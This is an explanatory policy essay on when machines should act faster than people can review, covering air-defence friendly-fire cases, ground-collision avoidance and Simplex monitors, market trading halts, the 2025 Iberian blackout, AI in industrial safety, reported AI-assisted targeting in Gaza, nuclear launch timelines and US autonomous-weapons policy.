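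Press reports point to a fighter pilot rather than a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* says that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti jet. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that an unnamed American official told The Wall Street Journal that one pilot had fired three missiles. Iranian pilots had an obvious reason to take credit, and Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that they later claimed on state television that their raid into Kuwait had caused the confusion.

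In the second case, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*. The pilot is in good condition, and a full investigation has begun.

No final report on either case appears to be public, so neither is strong evidence about automation. If the early accounts are right, people in cockpits chose the targets, and having a person approve every shot did not prevent the mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed four F-15Es destroyed by early October, and friendly fire accounted for three of them.

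### Attackers that nobody fired at

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and that nobody fired an interceptor. An early military assessment reported in the press suggested instead that the drone had flown too low for the base's radar.

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If soldiers mistook the drone for their own, the base needed a better way to tell friendly drones from hostile ones. If the radar missed it, neither a faster crew nor an automatic mode could have responded to it. The base also seems to have had few ways to shoot a drone down.

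Gopalaswamy and Dant pair this with an incident in which there was plenty of time. In December 2023 drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them, but two weeks of warning was of little use because the base could not establish what they were for and nobody there had the authority to act.

### More time or better information

In every case where a crew fired by mistake, it fired soon enough but at the wrong target. Misidentification was the more common failure, and its causes varied. The *Vincennes* crew misread good data, the Patriot computer misclassified aircraft, and the Iranian operator relied on a radar that other soldiers had set up wrongly. Neither people nor machines were reliable enough in these cases to justify giving either the final decision in every engagement.

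Speed still matters. The crews that shot down the Tornado and Flight 752 had a minute or less, and might have identified their targets correctly with more time. Fear of being too slow also makes crews fire early, so a shortage of time can cause an accident that looks like simple misidentification.

A delay's value depends on what the crew can learn during it. With a few more seconds, the crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have seen it change course. The captain of the *Vincennes* waited and heard the same error repeated. After the *Gettysburg* fired, new information arrived almost at once, but nobody acted on it for several minutes.

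The Patriot figures allow a rough estimate of how much an independent check might help. Suppose a second radar would have recognised nine out of ten friendly aircraft that the first mistook for missiles, but would have mistaken one in 100 real missiles for friendly aircraft. Over the 30 days, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would fall from 2 to 0.2, while the expected number of missiles let through would rise by only 0.09. Having an operator look at the same screen for another ten seconds would not have this benefit, because the screen would still show a missile.

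### The successes that nobody investigates

Accidents are a biased sample. The Navy wrote 152 pages about the *Gettysburg*'s mistake, but a crew that correctly shoots down a drone may get a line in a press release. A crew that correctly doubts the computer and holds its fire may leave no public record. The near miss with the third F/A-18 became known only because another jet had crashed.

Many engagements end without an accident. Between October 2023 and the shootdown, the Houthis tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the Navy's investigation, and more than 30 American warships have fought in such operations. Crews seem usually to avoid hitting their own side, but these figures don't count how often a person corrected the computer or the computer corrected a person.

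The cases therefore can't show whether crews make fewer mistakes with or without automatic modes. Crews also tend to switch to automatic during heavy attacks, so a simple comparison would make the mode seem responsible for errors that the attack made more likely. A fair test would need a record of every alarm, including those that crews rejected, or simulator trials in which the testers know what each target is. Armed forces probably hold some of this data but rarely publish it. For example, the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

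## How do engineers make a system safe when it must act before anyone can review?

Air-defence crews have an unusually hard problem because they must identify an enemy who may be trying to deceive them. Cars, stock exchanges and power grids also have to act within seconds, and engineers have found several ways to make that safer. Most systems use more than one.

### Acting only when a person no longer can

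Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) towards stationary traffic, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres a second every second. Once the brakes are on, it needs

30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres

to stop. A driver who takes 2 seconds to respond covers another 60 metres first, so needs 135 metres in total. An automatic brake that responds in 0.2 seconds needs 81 metres. The automation should therefore step in somewhere between 135 and 81 metres from the traffic. Any earlier, and it would interrupt drivers who were about to brake anyway. Any later, and it couldn't stop in time.

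That gap is 54 metres, or 1.8 seconds, and the extra stopping distance on a wet road takes up most of it. If the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the automatic brake needs about 119 metres to stop it. A system set to act at 81 metres would hit the traffic at about 62 km/h. Setting it to act at 120 metres on every road would prevent this, but on a dry road it would then act only half a second after an ordinary driver's last chance to brake.

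Steering complicates the choice further. By a rough calculation, a driver who swerves hard can move 2 metres sideways within about 27 metres of road. A driver who plans to change lanes may therefore still be in control well after the automatic braking system has classified them as out of control.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a fighter jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then hands back control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) explains that the system acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up.

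Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots fly low on purpose and may switch off a system that keeps taking over the controls. In a study that Hobbs and Li cite, one pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough for pilots to turn the system off.

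In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that his instructor, watching from another jet, understood the danger and radioed him three times to recover. The instructor had recognized the danger in time, but he could only use the radio, and the student was unconscious. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro estimates that the student had less than four seconds left.

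In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited the ground collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so either there have been no more saves since or nobody has updated the count. The count also depends partly on judgement, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up unaided. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving the F-22, but only one was a completely confirmed save.

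The potential benefit is larger than the count suggests. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, reports in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a missile battery because the ground is fixed and already mapped, and the system doesn't have to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Its mistakes are also less dangerous, since an unnecessary climb is usually harmless and a missile fired by mistake can kill someone. Waiting until the last moment is a good rule when the machine can identify the danger reliably, but it doesn't help if the machine has misidentified its target.

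### A simple controller around a complex one

A learned controller, such as a neural network that steers a car, may perform well even though no one can prove that it always will. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a design, Simplex, that addresses this problem. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, before the complex one can cause harm.

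The monitor can't wait until something has gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't crashed, but it isn't safe either, because nothing can stop it in time. The monitor has to keep the car in states from which the simple controller can still rescue it. If the simple controller only applies the brakes, with the same 0.2-second delay as before, those are the states in which

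distance to the wall ≥ 0.2 × speed + speed² ÷ 12.

At 30 metres a second this gives the same 81 metres. But suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, and the complex controller could accelerate by 3 metres a second every second between checks. By the next check the car could be 3 metres closer and slightly faster. The monitor should therefore let the complex controller continue only if the wall is at least 86 metres away. If the simple controller can still stop the car in time at every check, the car never hits the wall, whatever the complex controller does. The proof assumes that the brakes and distance sensor work and that the wall stays where it is.

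Engineers can therefore replace or retrain the complex controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues also classify Auto GCAS as this type of system, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design with neural networks on a small rover and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole on its end. The neural network ran in one part of a chip, and the monitor and simple controller ran in another, isolated part. On both machines, the simple controller prevented failures caused by the network. The isolation also helped with timing. Neural-network software is usually designed for good average speed, so an answer occasionally arrives late, and the monitor can then switch to the simple controller.

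Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable, and that communication between the two parts of the chip adds delay. Because both parts share one chip, a hardware fault could also disable both. The hardwired backup in a nuclear plant avoids that weakness by using separate equipment.

In some machines even the backup is too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup proposes a sequence of commands and a monitor checks it before accepting it. If a new sequence fails the check, the machine keeps following the last one that passed. In the paper's case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The proof of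 safety therefore depends on the monitor instead of the backup, and the monitor must predict the aircraft's motion correctly and quickly enough.

The simple controller doesn't need to do everything the complex one does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the design and requires only that the simple controller can keep the machine safe or make it safe again. But a safe machine can still fail at its task. An automated ambulance that brakes whenever it is uncertain, for example, might never hit anything but still arrive too late. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such monitors check for collisions and leaving the road, not whether the vehicle can still finish its journey.

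Simplex also requires someone to express safety as a condition the monitor can measure. Distance and speed are easy to measure. A monitor on a ship could also stop missiles from being fired into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. But it could not tell whether an object outside the corridor was hostile, because that depends on identification, which failed in many of the air-defence accidents.

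### Stopping first and reviewing later

American stock exchanges automatically stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. People use the pause to work out what has happened.

Even a very short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, prices fell so fast that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to investigate, but the official American inquiry found that buyers returned during the pause and prices soon began to recover.

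Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no such stop for its own orders. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software that it had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. On that server, new orders triggered an old function that kept buying and selling without tracking when those orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes it made some 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, found that 97 internal emails had pointed to an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

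Knight ended up with about $6.7 billion of shares that it had bought or sold by mistake. If its systems had automatically stopped trading at $200 million, the stop would have come after about 80 seconds and the loss would have been about $14 million, assuming the position grew steadily and the losses grew in proportion. Knight's staff would then have had time to look for the fault.

A stop can also make things worse if people expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January investors rushed to sell before the fall reached 7%, and the markets closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

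AI companies need halt orders too. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough for a training run that goes wrong over several hours. But an agent that issues two commands a second could issue 70 more before it stopped, and a halt order can't recall data the agent has already sent elsewhere. At the rate Knight was losing money, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so the total delay also includes the time it takes to notice the problem.

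This method works only if the system has a safe state in which it can wait without harm, and a ship under attack has none. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS puts the jet into a climb, which is safe long enough to give the pilot a chance to recover.

### Letting machines do what people can undo

People may also be too slow for cyber defence. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, cites an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software weakness after its disclosure. The average fell below a year in 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. These figures cover only weaknesses that attackers exploited, so they exaggerate the danger from a typical one. But a defender who takes weeks to approve each repair will sometimes be too late.

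The piece proposes separating reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that could spread, instead of requiring a person to review every action. These distinctions can be applied to an office network, for example.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm in the meantime | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an unfamiliar internet address for an hour | Yes, at once | A customer can't connect | The machine acts, and the block expires by itself |
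| Disconnect one laptop | Yes, in minutes | One person can't work | The machine acts, and staff review it the same day |
| Disconnect a hospital's records server | Yes, in minutes | Doctors can't see patients' allergies | A person approves, unless the hospital has rehearsed working on paper |
| Wipe a server | Only from a good backup | Permanent loss of data | A person approves |

The formula for the missile-firing threshold, *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), also shows why reversibility matters. Here *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a missed attack. Suppose a successful attack would cost $500,000. Disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs about $50 in lost work, so the machine should disconnect it even if the chance of an attack is only 1 in 10,000. Wiping a server by mistake might cost $100,000, so the chance of an attack would have to exceed 1 in 6 to justify wiping it. A machine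 with only modest accuracy can therefore be useful if its actions are cheap to undo.

Sorting actions only by whether someone can undo them is not enough, because a reversible action can cause permanent harm. Staff can reconnect the hospital server in minutes, but nobody can undo a wrong prescription written while it was off. An attacker who learned what triggers the defence could also make it disconnect thousands of laptops, which would do far more harm than disconnecting one. Engineers would reduce that risk by requiring a person's approval once the machine has taken a set number of actions in an hour.

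### Deciding earlier and checking afterwards

With pre-authorised rules, people make the decision before the event. The Cipher Brief piece argues that responsibility then falls more on those who built and tested the system, set its authority and approved its use than on the operator. It says that if a reviewer can't really check a decision, the organisation should slow the system or narrow its scope until review is possible, or else admit that the system is autonomous and design the controls accordingly.

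Auto GCAS shows how much work this takes. The system was technically ready in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it couldn't show how often each kind of accident happened. His own review found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. The Air Force then approved the system for some jets, and it entered service in 2014.

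Before that, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the usual statistical rule, this gives 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 recoveries. Regulators require far greater reliability from a civil airliner's critical electronics, but Auto GCAS is meant to act only when the pilot is about to die, so even one failure in 560 would be much better than having no system. The greater concern is that it might act when it shouldn't, which is why its designers put "do no harm" first.

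Review continues after each save. During the 2016 flight, neither the instructor nor anyone else could tell whether the student had woken up or the computer had taken over. They worked it out afterwards from the cockpit recording. This review can't help that pilot, but it can show whether the system intervenes too early or too late.

Rules written in advance cover only the situations people thought of. They can also stay in place after the reasons for them are gone, like the old function on Knight's server, which the firm had stopped using years earlier. A pre-authorised rule therefore needs an owner who retests it when the equipment around it changes, and someone with the authority to withdraw it.

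### Buying more time

Sometimes the best answer is to give people longer to decide, and the simplest way to do that is to slow down. In the earlier example, cutting the car's speed from 30 to 20 metres a second shortens the stopping distance more than replacing the driver with an automatic brake. At 20 metres a second, the car stops in 33 metres once the brakes are on. A driver with a 2-second delay needs 73 metres in total, less than the 81 metres that the automatic brake needed at 30 metres a second.

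Better-placed sensors can help too. An earthquake sends out weak, fast waves followed by stronger, slower ones. Japan's railways have seismometers near the coast that detect the fast waves and cut power to the bullet trains, making them brake. If the fast waves travel at 6.5 km a second and the strong ones at 3.5 km a second, they arrive about 13 seconds apart at a place 100 km from the earthquake and less than 3 seconds apart at 20 km. The time the computers take to respond must be subtracted from these figures. In 13 seconds, a train travelling at 270 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² would slow to about 230 km/h and lose about a quarter of its kinetic energy. In the great earthquake of March 2011, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed.

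Storage can give people much more time. Designers of British reactors normally have to make them safe for half an hour without operators, but the American AP1000 reactor can cool itself for 72 hours without operators or mains electricity, mainly by letting water flow down from tanks above the reactor. Hardening a target also gives people more time to decide, because the target can survive for longer. In a data centre with fire-resistant walls, for example, staff can check an alarm before gas floods the room.

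All these methods have drawbacks, such as a slower journey or a bigger tank. People are also tempted to use up the safety margin. Drivers may go faster when their cars have better brakes, and a grid company may run its lines closer to their limits because nothing has gone wrong so far.

### When automatic protection spreads the failure

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. Equipment meant to protect individual power stations helped cause the collapse.

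ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European grid operators, calls the event the first blackout of its kind. The voltage was too high, whereas operators usually worry about having too little power. The official inquiry, led by experts from two grid companies outside the affected area, found no single cause.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and many Spanish power stations were absorbing it that day. Each was also set to disconnect when the voltage got too high, to protect its own equipment. But a disconnected station no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next one disconnected.

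When each disconnection raises the voltage, a small difference in the grid's condition can determine whether it loses one power station or all of them. In an invented example, one station disconnects at 435 kilovolts (kV), the next at 436, the next at 437, and so on. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.8 kV, the first takes it only to 435.8 and no other station disconnects. If each raises it by 1.2 kV, the first takes it to 436.2, which disconnects the next, and so on through every station.

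In the real sequence, from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), operators had almost no time to act. The last row comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Seconds since the first major disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts began to disconnect across five provinces | 20 |
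| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were disconnected | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France was cut | 27 |

Some of the protection also acted too soon. Power Magazine reports that some generators were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than required, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Settings that looked cautious to the owner of one power station endangered the whole grid.

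Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. They had switched some off minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and only about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32. There was no time to connect the rest. Spain's wide voltage limits left even less time. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of 0 to 5 kV. The usual European limit of 420 kV would have left 15 to 20 kV. If the voltage were rising by half a kilovolt a second, the wider margin would have lasted 30 to 40 seconds instead of at most 10.

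The last line of defence worked as designed, but it was meant for power shortages, not high voltage. When a grid has too little power, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance. Disconnecting customers doesn't correct high voltage and can raise it further, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages.

EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found that there had been earlier warnings. Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits, and generators and customers had often been disconnected as a result. EPRI considers such disconnections in normal operation a symptom of a wider problem with voltage control. The inquiry now recommends that grid companies investigate every unexpected disconnection. Each earlier one had probably seemed minor because the generator could reconnect. Treating reversible actions as harmless can likewise lead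 people to overlook a wider problem.

The inquiry recommends automatic switching for the shunt reactors, power stations that respond to the voltage itself, and checks that their protection settings suit the whole grid. It doesn't recommend a return to manual control. Automatic protection had been too slow in one place and too quick in another, and nobody had tested how the parts would behave together.

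### Does AI belong in the fast path?

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants, CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies say that AI such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that such AI is unreliable and may make up plausible but false answers. They also warn that it may not meet strict timing requirements or qualify for safety certification, and that its decisions are hard to explain to an auditor.

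Language models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the argument about false answers but does little to weaken the others. A relay has to disconnect a short circuit in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a language model that writes out its reasoning. A better average score also doesn't prove that a model will respond correctly in a rare emergency, whereas engineers can prove quite a lot about a simple comparison between a voltage and a limit.

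The guidance is less strict about smaller models. It notes that some modern industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect unusual readings or help keep equipment in a known safe state. These can be fast enough, but under the guidance operators should also set performance and safety limits that trigger a return to non-AI control. This is in effect a Simplex design, in which the AI works inside limits that simpler equipment enforces. Auto GCAS, which has one of the best records of any system that overrides a person, contains no machine learning.

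AI may be more useful where there is time to check its work. Spain's grid depended on the protection settings of so many power stations and rooftop solar systems that a small team could not easily compare them by hand. A language model could read the manuals and test records over several weeks and list the settings that looked wrong, and an engineer could check each one before anybody changed it.

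## What do laws and military policies require when decisions take seconds?

A larger water tank gives reactor operators more time to decide, and commanders could also deliberately lengthen some military deadlines. Other deadlines depend on physical facts that a ship's crew can't control, such as how fast a missile approaches.

Lawmakers need to distinguish between time limits imposed by an attack and those people have created. If a ship has only seconds to defend itself, a rule guaranteeing a minute of human thought would lose the ship, but a rule can require more time where people have made it short.

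| Decision | What sets the deadline | What would give people longer |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at a missile approaching a ship | The missile's speed and the radar's horizon | Earlier detection, up to a point |
| Approving a strike on a person in a known building | How many strikes commanders want each day | Fewer strikes or more reviewers |
| Launching land-based nuclear missiles before enemy warheads destroy them | A policy of not waiting for the warheads to land | Relying on weapons that would survive the attack |

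Some deadlines are set partly by physics and partly by choice. An interceptor in orbit has only a couple of minutes to reach a rising missile, but a government chose to defend itself that way. A practical test is to ask what would be lost if the decision took five minutes longer.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. According to the sources, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the military knew the system was wrong about roughly one person in ten.

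The Israeli military rejected this account in a response published by The Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The two sides disagree about what the software did. They may disagree less about the reviews, because a rule can require an independent examination and an officer can still finish it in 20 seconds. The military's statement describes the rule but not how long analysts took.

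If the officers' account is right, the military chose to keep the reviews short. They said it often struck people at home, so analysts were not racing an incoming weapon. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking them for five minutes each would take about 3,080 hours, or roughly four working weeks for 20 analysts. A target might move during a longer review, and the military would then miss some chances to strike, but that is a much smaller loss than losing a ship.

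Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but many lawyers regard these duties as binding on every country by custom. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A gunner with seven seconds can't verify much, but an army that could have taken five minutes to check a target has a weaker excuse for taking 20 seconds, though the treaty sets no minimum time.

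### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites take about a minute to detect the launch, officers need several more minutes to assess it and reach the president, and crews need a few minutes to receive and carry out an order. If American land-based missiles have to launch before the warheads arrive, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, and would have even less if a submarine fired from near the coast.

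Physics sets the half-hour flight time, but governments choose whether to treat it as a deadline. The United States has about 400 nuclear missiles in silos, whose positions its rivals know. Roughly half of its deployed warheads are on submarines, which an enemy can't reliably find at sea. A president who relied on the submarines could wait to see whether anything landed. Every false alarm would then end as Petrov's did, when no missile arrived.

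If a country waits to launch, it could lose the missiles in its silos, and the attack might kill the president or cut communications with the submarines. It therefore needs a chain of command that would survive. Some opponents also warn that if both sides made their missiles slower to launch, they might race to make them ready again in a crisis. That objection applies to physical changes, such as storing warheads separately, but it is weaker against a plan to leave the missiles as they are and not fire them on a warning alone.

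In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, but later presidents have kept the option. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment rules out letting a computer launch nuclear weapons by itself, but it doesn't give the president more time to decide.

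### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Paul Scharre, whose account of the Aegis key switch appeared earlier, led the group that drafted the 2012 version and described the new text as the first major update (Scharre, 2023).

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An autonomous weapon is *operator-supervised* if an operator can watch and stop it (roughly, a person on the loop). A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected (roughly, a person in the loop).

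The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the earlier version. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but the directive does not specify a number of seconds. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for copying this phrase from the 2012 text without clarifying it. The phrase is deliberately vague. A 2018 US government paper explained that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement can include deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without controlling each shot.

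Other parts of the text are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Displays must show operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The military must test weapons realistically against enemies who adapt.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more missiles than a crew could handle one by one. The exempt weapons may target equipment, such as missiles and drones, but not people. Phalanx and Patriot easily meet these conditions.

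An exempt weapon skips the senior review, but its designers must still allow for human judgement and test the weapon. The directive calls a weapon operator-supervised if operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which might be only after the first shot. A crew with two seconds to react can perhaps stop a gun from firing on a second target, but probably can't stop it from firing on the first.

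The exemption covers "local defense", which would be an odd description of the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, since they would protect a whole country. These interceptors would probably need the senior review unless an operator selects each target. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The larger gap is that the directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review and does not apply to systems that aren't weapons. A program that suggests people to attack could therefore avoid the review altogether, even if an officer takes only 20 seconds to approve each one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system itself.

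### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) seems to overstate the strategy's effect when it concludes that the human-judgement requirement was "apparently removed". In late March the Congressional Research Service still described the directive containing that requirement as current policy, and in June the president ordered an update to the directive, which would make little sense if its central rule had already been removed.

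That order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required annual reviews afterwards. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but doesn't specify who would provide it. Senator Ruben Gallego, who was worried about the speed, asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

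On 16 September, nearly two weeks after the deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 text as the Pentagon's rule. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. American law requires it to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, but does not require it to tell the public.

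Congress has been working on its own rules in the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's version stresses human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility" while urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* links to concern about AI-generated target lists. Covering planning would address the problem reported in Gaza more directly than another rule about the weapon itself. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

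Rules also need staff to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that government auditors found the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

### A five-second minimum

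Neither the directive nor the committee bills, as reported, set a minimum time. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting engagement.

The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and aircraft when time is not critical. It would exclude vehicle protection systems, defences against rockets and mortars, and other interceptions of incoming munitions. Commanders could waive the five-second minimum when operations required it, or set a longer one. The proposal therefore follows quite closely the distinction between time limits set by physics and those set by choice.

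The delay would usually do little harm. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds, which rarely matters to a ship that can hit it from several kilometres away. A fixed delay is also easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement, because an inspector can check it in a log. It would also prevent a system from recommending a strike and carrying it out in the same instant.

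The choice of five seconds is harder to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies mainly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, which it reads as showing that people can't build even minimal awareness in under three seconds and that extra time helps less after about seven. But in one of the driving studies described earlier, people needed at least seven seconds just to take in the traffic around them.

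Combat also differs from driving. A driver sees the road directly, already recognizes cars, and mostly has to steer or brake. A weapons operator may see only symbols that the same computer put on a screen, and has to decide whether one of them is an enemy. This suggests that operators need longer than drivers. But many of the drivers had been reading or watching videos, whereas an operator on watch may have followed the target for minutes and so need less time. Driving studies can't show which effect is larger.

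To support an upper limit, the article cites combat research in which identification got worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. The more basic problem with this evidence is that the people in that research were looking at old information. An operator who waits ten seconds with a live display sees ten more seconds of the target's movement, which might well help.

The proposal's main example is the British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in 2003. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry says the crew had about a minute. Under either estimate, the minimum would not have applied, because the proposal excludes incoming munitions and the computer had classified the jet as a missile. The crews that hit American F/A-18s in 2003 and 2024 also believed they faced missiles, or their computer had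 classified the jets as missiles. An exclusion based on the target's type fails when the system misidentifies the target, which is when a review would be most useful.

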